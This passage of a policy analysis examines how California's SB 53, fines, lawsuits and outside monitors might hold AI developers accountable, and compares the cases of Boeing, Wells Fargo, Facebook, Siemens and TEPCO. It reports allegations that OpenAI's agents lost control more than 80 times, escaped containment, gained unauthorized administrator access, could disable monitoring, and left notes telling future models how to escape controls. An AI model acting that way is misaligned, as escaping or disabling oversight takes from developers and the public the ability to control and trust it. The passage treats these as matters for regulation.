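SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework or makes misleading statements about following it. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise in the framework is therefore binding only until the developer revises it. Anthropic, for example, could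 still have dropped its pause pledge if the pledge had been in a framework under SB 53.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that only exposed data might not qualify, so developers may not have had to report some of the incidents of 2026.

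SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The retaliation protection doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients, so it might not cover an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to METR instead of the attorney general.

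### A federal law could strengthen or weaken these duties

The FRONTIER Act would have independent organizations review the largest developers' safety work. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties, and its requirements grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill came out of a 269-page draft from June. That draft would have required twice-yearly audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, by organizations certified by a federal body, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). SB 53 has no such requirement, so regular audits would increase p.

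The June draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics say this is hard to distinguish from abolishing them, according to Tech Times. In November 2025, Bonta and 35 other attorneys general opposed an earlier attempt to override state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

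A developer would need the goodwill of only one administration if the federal government were the sole enforcer, but it would have to satisfy officials of both parties if several states could also act. Giving up some state enforcement in exchange for federal auditors might still be worthwhile if the auditors found breaches that states would miss. General consumer-protection laws would remain in force, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), so states could still sue over misleading statements. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House might vote on a combined package in December.

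### How the fines compare with revenue

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

These fines are too small to deter a breach by themselves. Suppose a company of this size would have to delay a release to follow its framework, and the delay would cost it 1 percent of one week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. Even if it were certain to get caught, it would save money by violating the framework and paying California's maximum fine for one violation. A state could claim several violations, but it would need at least four for the fines to exceed the cost of the delay.

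The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, or 200 times New York's highest fine. A 10 percent chance of such a fine would be an expected loss of $60 million. A percentage cap also rises as a company grows, so it remains a stronger deterrent than a fixed sum. European regulators can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost it more than the fine.

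Even if the fine is small, an official finding that a developer had broken its safety framework would give customers, investors and other regulators evidence they could act on. The company would also find this harder to dismiss than a critic's report.

### A framework the developer writes itself

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times in 2026. An early allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, requires safeguards against misbehavior by such models. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

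Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company said its tests and experts had found that this model did not have it, but acknowledged that it has no definitive test for it. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

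OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a clarification published with the release does not help anyone who relied on the earlier text. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer could gain from drafting its framework loosely.

In May OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. It describes risk tiers one to three for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published these tiers for GPT-6 Astra or for two earlier releases (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*; Capital, *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*). OpenAI answered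 that it complies with the law and had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control.

The text of the *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports each side. In it, OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk, and that it documents the results in the public documents SB 53 calls transparency reports. OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that it will publish a tier for every model, and the framework has no tiers for manipulation of the public. The Midas Project has a reasonable argument that readers should be able to find the results for loss of control, but it is less clear that omitting a tier number breaks the law. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

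The Midas Project is not a neutral party, since OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. But Johnston describes SB 53 accurately. Nolan quotes him as saying that the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it." In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex.

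### Evidence that only the state can demand

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general asked it for internal records. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, requests all materials about concerns, complaints or recommendations for more safeguards during testing. It also asks about any model that had left notes telling future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls.

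Records like these can show what managers knew before an incident, but developers rarely publish them. If a manager had overruled an engineer's warning that a test environment was insecure, the incident would look less like incompetence and more like a choice. A technical report on the attack could be fully accurate and still omit the warning.

In September Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A court can enforce a subpoena, but not a letter. His office says OpenAI still hasn't answered some of its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information.

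According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The public reports didn't show this. OpenAI published six cases when it launched its framework for reporting misalignment in September. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and OpenAI had said the six were not a full account, but the difference suggests how incomplete a voluntary list can be.

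### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, CNA reports.

California's first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. To win on deception, the state would have to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that it intended to mislead them.

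OpenAI could point out that it had published reports describing misbehavior by its models, including one the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Those reports weaken the claim that it hid the danger. But a warning in a technical report may not correct a broader assurance that many more people saw, so much could depend on the wording and audience of each statement.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't rest on any promise, so if it succeeds, a developer that never promised to test safely could be liable too.

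Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Those 80 are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have done no damage outside the company.

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, or about ten minutes of revenue. A court could instead count, for example, each person who received a misleading statement as a violation. With a million such people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

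A court order could matter more than the penalties because it could turn OpenAI's assurances about containment and monitoring into duties that the company can't revise. If the company disobeyed the order, it would risk further penalties for contempt. Taking away the profits from a breach directly reduces G. For example, a developer that gained $50 million by skipping a safeguard would have to hand over all of it if caught.

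OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure framework. Anthropic's break-ins support his claim that other developers face the same challenge, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. Steps taken after July can't show that testing was safe before then, though they are relevant to whether a court needs to order further changes. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading or its testing was unsafe.

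Bonta brought the case even though California has much to lose by driving AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Developers that had expected the state to protect its tax revenue now have reason to raise their estimate of L. But Bonta might still accept a mild settlement, which would lower that estimate again.

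Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and it named Altman personally. Four of the suit's ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, and another alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases concern a consumer product, but they could help settle how specific a safety statement must be before a company is liable for it.

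### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a public promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company may make fewer promises or word them more vaguely. Suppose a precise promise brings a developer goodwill worth 10 and a vague one brings 6. Without liability, every developer prefers the precise promise. Now suppose that courts punish broken promises, but that only precise ones are clear enough to enforce. A reformed developer expects to lose 1 from this liability, and a developer that is only pretending to have reformed expects to lose 5. The reformed developer still gains 9 from being precise, but the pretender would gain only 5, so it chooses to be vague. A precise promise is then evidence that the developer has reformed.

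This stops working if courts also punish honest mistakes. If a reformed developer expects to lose 5 as well, it too will prefer to be vague, and observers can no longer tell it from an unreformed one. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

OpenAI's documents offer some evidence that companies hedge. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires it to follow, OpenAI says that most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" and may change substantially. The framework doesn't assign specific safeguards to each tier, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released and covers internal use only in some cases, although the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework, and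 the company presents important ones to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

OpenAI keeps its more ambitious commitments in the Preparedness Framework, which it says can go beyond current legal requirements. It published the separate legal document three months after the Midas Project tried to hold it to the Preparedness Framework under SB 53. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to shield those commitments from enforcement, but the separation could also be innocent, because OpenAI wrote the new document to satisfy European rules as well and the two frameworks define catastrophic risk differently. The separation also protects OpenAI only partly, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

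Other evidence points the opposite way. The legal document covers loss of control and manipulation as separate categories of risk, so the law may have led OpenAI to address subjects that its voluntary framework had left out. In the document, OpenAI also firmly promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, though it decides what is acceptable. Since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI has also promised embedded evaluators and faster incident reports, and it signed the White House Accord with five other companies. It made most of these promises under intense pressure after the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show what a company would do under less pressure.

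In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company mainly concerned with avoiding liability would be unlikely to ask for more. But Fortune (2026) cites an expert who said that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The request could also help the company's image after the attack.

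Liability may discourage candor more than it discourages promises. California's complaint cites 80 losses of control, a figure that came from OpenAI. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could disable monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Managers at other developers may conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems or write them down.

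A drop in self-reporting could cancel out the effect of a higher penalty. In the earlier example, a company's own reports exposed 60 percent of breaches, outsiders caught a fifth of the rest, and the penalty was 200, for an expected loss of 136. If lawsuits raise the penalty to 300 but the company then reports only 30 percent of breaches, the chance of detection falls from 68 to 44 percent and the expected loss falls to 132, so deterrence is slightly weaker.

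Lawmakers can reduce this effect by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself and by giving companies credit for reporting early. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, which makes it less risky for a company to be candid with the state, but means the public must rely on officials to act on the reports. Audits like those Illinois will require and the FRONTIER Act proposes would also make detection less dependent on a company's willingness to report its own failures.

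## Offenders in other industries under outside oversight

AI developers have had only a few years to promise reform, but aircraft makers, banks and power companies have been doing so for decades, often with a court or regulator checking on them. Some of these companies broke their new promises too, while others changed, though one took more than seven years to satisfy its regulator.

### Boeing's agreement without a monitor

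Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps certain promises for a set time. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, about the plane's flight-control software. It promised to run a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, and to report on its progress for three years.

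The agreement put Boeing's total payment at $2.5 billion, but most of this was compensation to airlines, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them. The fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated that Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A fine equal to the gain can't deter by itself, because the expected fine (the fine times the probability of being caught) is then never more than the gain.

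Prosecutors decided not to impose a corporate monitor on Boeing, meaning an outsider appointed under a settlement to check that a company reforms. They reasoned that few employees had taken part in the deception, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that Boeing had already reorganized its engineers and changed its top leadership. But Boeing's record included a criminal conviction in 1989, a procurement-fraud settlement in 2006 and an FAA settlement over safety and quality in 2015. It had also hindered the new investigation for the first six months.

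On 5 January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. The agreement's term ended two days later, as the families' lawyer Paul Cassell notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing told ABC News that it had honored the terms, according to *Boeing breached non-prosecution agreement, DOJ says* (2024).

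Prosecutors gave their reasons in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had set up a central compliance office and trained staff to be open with regulators, which addressed the original deception. But it had not sufficiently extended these anti-fraud controls to its factories. It had received hundreds of reports of problems with the stamps employees use to confirm that work is finished, and some employees in South Carolina had stamped steps that nobody had completed. Senior executives had also prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work, which Boeing's own assessments had identified as a risk.

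Boeing had therefore fixed the part of the company that prosecutors had charged, but failed in a related part. A monitor might have followed up the reports from the factories, but one hired to look for fraud against regulators might also have ignored them, so a monitor's scope matters as much as the decision to appoint one. Similarly, experts told Fortune (2024) that lasting reform under Boeing's next deal could depend on how much power its monitor had.

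In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept three years of probation with an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. After President Trump took office, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing agreed instead to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The new deal replaced the monitor with a consultant whom Boeing could choose.

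Prosecutors defended their deal with Boeing by arguing that the company had made meaningful progress, that the FAA was watching it more closely, and that a jury might acquit it. Judge O'Connor called the risk of acquittal "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He concluded that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to refuse it. Families disagreed about the deal. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 supported it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In March 2026, an appeals court turned down the families who opposed it, and in May it refused to reconsider, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

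Boeing paid a lot of money for breaking its deferred prosecution agreement but avoided the conviction that was supposed to follow. Other companies can now expect that the threat behind such an agreement may weaken when a new administration takes over or when the offender is important to the country.

### Growth limits that end on proof of reform

After the panel blew off, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 Max planes a month, although Boeing had once built more than 50. The agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025), and to 47 in May 2026 (AviationPros, *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*). In July 2026, Boeing was still stabilizing production at 47 and planned to go to 52 next (Khaleej Times, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, 2026).

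To get the limit raised, Boeing had to show that it could build more planes safely, and it lost sales for as long as it couldn't. The FAA could keep the limit in place without proving a new offense. Planes are easy to count, so Boeing could hardly have exceeded the limit in secret. By contrast, the FAA's proposed fine for a series of violations, including interference with safety officials' independence, was $3.1 million, about 1 percent of either criminal fine.

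The FAA has also returned some of Boeing's power to certify its own planes. Since September 2025, the FAA (2025) and Boeing have issued airworthiness certificates for some models on alternating weeks. If more faults turn up in planes that Boeing certified than in those the FAA certified, inspectors will have evidence that Boeing is being lax.

Wells Fargo spent much longer under a growth limit. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion (Banking Dive's figure). The bank also had to replace three directors, according to ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

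Wells Fargo had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements before the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted its asset cap that June. The Federal Reserve also made its own assessment, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). It kept the rest of the order in force for another nine months (American Banker, *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*) and ended it only after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). Keeping the rest of the order in force was sensible if, as in Phelan's model, an actor's behavior is most revealing just after it regains trust.

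Such a cap can make real reform cheaper for a bank than superficial changes, but only if reviewers are unlikely to accept the superficial ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year under the cap costs the bank 3 units, and that real reform costs 4 and takes two years, for a total loss of 10. Superficial changes cost only 1, but if reviewers have a 10 percent chance of accepting them each year, the bank will wait ten years on average and lose 31. If more lenient reviewers have a 50 percent chance of accepting them, the average wait falls to two years and the loss to 7, which is less than the bank would lose by reforming.

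The cap did not prevent all further harm. In 2022 the US consumer-finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling loans and accounts, and some of that conduct took place while the cap was in force. The bank was also slow to satisfy regulators about its mortgage business, where two orders from 2011 ended only in February 2025. The Federal Reserve's approval shows that the bank met the Fed's conditions, but there is no similar bank without a cap to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the cap caused.

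### Assessors chosen by the offender

Facebook had outside assessors but no limit on its growth. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. A 2012 order required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy controls, run a privacy program, and have an outside assessor review the program every two years for 20 years. The order also let the FTC threaten Facebook with fines, since the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception but can for breaking an order.

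Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that the privacy controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed the data of a large number of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. PwC had examined whether the controls operated as described, a much narrower question than whether Facebook was protecting its users.

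In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order. The fine was about 9 percent of the company's revenue the previous year, but its share price rose on the news, apparently because investors had feared worse. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak. The new order gave the FTC the right to approve the assessor, barred the assessor from relying primarily on management's word, and required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken its privacy promises again, and cited gaps that the new assessor had found. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. Whoever is right, the stricter terms seem to have produced a more critical assessor.

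*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

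The Gujarat result is better evidence than any single corporate scandal because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, and measuring smoke is easier than judging a company's culture. But the result supports O'Connor's objection to letting Boeing choose the consultant who assesses its reforms.

### New leaders

A change of leadership is weak evidence of reform by itself, because most boards would replace a chief executive after a serious scandal. If 95 percent of reformed companies and 85 percent of companies pretending to reform would do this, the change raises the odds that a company has reformed by only 12 percent.

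Prosecutors gave Boeing credit for new leaders in 2021, but its new chief executive had joined the board in 2009 and served on it while the company developed the Max. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reports that Boeing changed its senior leadership again after the 2024 accident. Wells Fargo first promoted Tim Sloan, who had worked there for almost three decades, then hired Charlie Scharf from outside after Sloan left in 2019. The bank satisfied the Federal Reserve under Scharf. Facebook's shareholders couldn't have replaced Zuckerberg against his will because he controlled most of the votes.

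The German engineering company Siemens made the most thorough change. According to US authorities, it had paid about $1.4 billion in bribes around the world. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to US charges over its accounts and internal controls, and its penalties in the United States and Germany came to about $1.6 billion. By then it had hired Peter Löscher, its first chief executive from outside the company, and replaced most of its top managers. It also offered amnesty to employees who told investigators what they knew, and hired hundreds of compliance staff. Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, served as its monitor until 2012.

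An outsider who took no part in the old misconduct has less reason to hide it, which raises s, the chance that the company's own reports reveal a breach. The amnesty also helped, because junior staff could speak without losing their jobs. In 2013 Siemens told Brazilian authorities about its own part in a price-fixing cartel for rail contracts. This is good evidence of reform, although the authorities gave the company leniency in return.

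Siemens introduced the new leaders, the amnesty and the monitor at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. Its misconduct did not end entirely. In 2024 a US energy company that had belonged to Siemens pleaded guilty to using competitors' confidential information in a 2019 bid. But no bribery scandal as large as the earlier one has come to light since the monitor left.

### TEPCO's return to nuclear power

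The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) shows that changing leaders may achieve little. Its president and chairman resigned in 2002 after it emerged that the company had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. In 2007 it admitted to concealing more problems. In 2008 it had an internal estimate that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but it had not built defenses against one that high by 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns there.

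TEPCO then promised to put safety first and sought to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority approved the designs of two of the plant's reactors in 2017, but in 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and TEPCO had left broken intruder detectors without adequate replacements. The regulator lifted the ban at the end of 2023, after further inspections.

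In November 2025, the governor of the local prefecture approved a restart of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant (*Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*). TEPCO restarted Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, a day late because a setting error had kept an alarm from sounding (The Japan News, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay*, 2026). It then halted the reactor twice because of alarms (CNA, *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant*). Commercial operation began on 16 April, seven weeks later than planned.

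The plant's superintendent, Takeyuki Inagaki, told CNA that the first alarm was not serious enough to require a halt, but that he ordered one because his staff were worried. If his account is accurate, TEPCO accepted a costly delay out of caution, as it had promised, though it was under close watch at the time. CNA also reports that half of Unit 6's workers had never worked at an operating plant, which is reason to doubt TEPCO's skill even if it is sincere.

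In November 2026 TEPCO announced that Unit 7 would be delayed by more than a year because it was behind in building a required counterterrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Because the facility is either finished or not, TEPCO has little room to pretend it has met this requirement.

The regulator has been firm even though the government wants the electricity. The government's target is for nuclear power to supply 20 percent of the country's energy mix by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 percent, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). TEPCO has also recently seen the regulator act against another company. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The regulator said it would pause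 its review of the plant, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant*, and later announced that Chubu had tried to cover up evidence. In September Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors, and its president and chairman resigned.

### Whether monitors and deferred prosecutions reduce repeat offending

Researchers can't say with any confidence whether monitors and deferred prosecutions work in general. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether these agreements reduced corporate crime. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 percent of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. That figure shows that repeat offending is common,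 but it isn't the share of companies that reoffend after a settlement. Company size may also explain some of the repeat settlements, because large companies have more employees who might break the law and they attract more investigators.

Comparing companies that had monitors with those that did not could easily mislead, because prosecutors tend to appoint monitors where they expect trouble. Suppose 50 percent of troubled companies reoffend without a monitor and 35 percent with one, while 15 percent of healthier companies reoffend without one. If prosecutors appoint monitors only at troubled companies, monitored companies will reoffend more than twice as often as the others, even though the monitors reduced reoffending by nearly a third.

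Monitors also find offenses that would otherwise stay hidden, so they can seem to make companies worse even when they improve them. Suppose monitors cut the true offense rate at troubled companies from 50 to 35 percent. If authorities detect 80 percent of offenses at monitored companies and 40 percent elsewhere, the recorded rate will be 28 percent with monitors and 20 percent without. Selection can also leave a troubled company without a monitor. In 2021, prosecutors judged that Boeing didn't need one, and they were wrong about its factories.

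*Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), by the legal scholar Veronica Root Martinez, argues that the public usually can't learn what a monitor found or whether the company reformed. This secrecy makes it harder to study whether monitors work. Prosecutors could produce better evidence by publishing outcomes and, in borderline cases, choosing at random which companies get a monitor.

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues reviewed studies of how authorities deter corporate crime. Single measures, including punishment alone, had little consistent effect, while combinations did better. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied US industrial facilities that had promised regulators they would police their own compliance with air-pollution law. Facilities under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to follow through,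 and those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to, which suggests that voluntary promises work worst for the companies that most need to reform.

### Two industries that policed themselves

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on interviews and industry documents. Operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry, so each had a reason to care about the worst performer's safety.

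The chemical industry had a similar motive after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1988, its US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness. The two bodies enforced their standards very differently.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams that include staff from other operators visit every plant | Members mostly assess themselves |
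| Ranking | Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others | No ranking in front of peers in the early years |
| Insurance | The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account | No similar link |
| Regulator behind it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant | Regulators enforce the law but not the program's codes |

Rees found that embarrassment in front of other chief executives was a strong motive. But it wasn't always enough, and peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would act. INPO criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment, and the company's top executives left.

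Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The drop fits Rees's account but doesn't prove it. Every US operator had joined INPO, so there was no comparison group, and the regulator had tightened its own rules at the same time. INPO's inspections could also miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught. Acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

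Responsible Care is easier to evaluate because many chemical companies never joined. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the pollution reports that US plants must file with the government to study more than 3,500 plants from the late 1980s to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in their industry. They could benefit from the program's reputation without any serious risk of expulsion.

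Later research complicates this result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for the kinds of companies that chose to join and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion paper, they found that membership made accidents much less likely. One possible explanation is that an accident is sudden, public and expensive for the company, whereas neighbors may never notice a gradual release. If so, a voluntary program may help companies prevent harm that also affects them, but do little about harm that falls on other people. From 2005 the trade association required members to get outside certification, so the early studies don't describe the later program.

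### What AI companies can and can't borrow

Growth limits look like the most useful measure to adapt to AI. A regulator or court could limit how much computing power an offending developer uses for training, or how many agents it runs internally, until outside reviewers confirm that it has fixed its containment. Computing power can be counted, though less easily than planes. The developer would also have to prove that it had reformed, instead of others having to prove a breach.

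But the FAA and the Federal Reserve already had power over the companies they restrained. No US agency licenses frontier developers, so a similar limit would need a new law, a court order or the developer's consent. Boeing's customers also had few alternatives. Boeing had more than 6,200 planes on order, and new buyers faced a wait until the 2030s. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival much faster, so a limit of the same length would hurt the developer far more. Officials might hesitate to impose one, especially if the rival were less careful.

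The pace of AI development is another obstacle to outside oversight. Wells Fargo was under its cap for more than seven years and Boeing's consultant has a two-year term, while OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and canceled its successor in the same month. Boeing's inspectors could build on earlier months' findings because the factory kept making the same plane, but findings about an AI developer can go out of date within weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warned.

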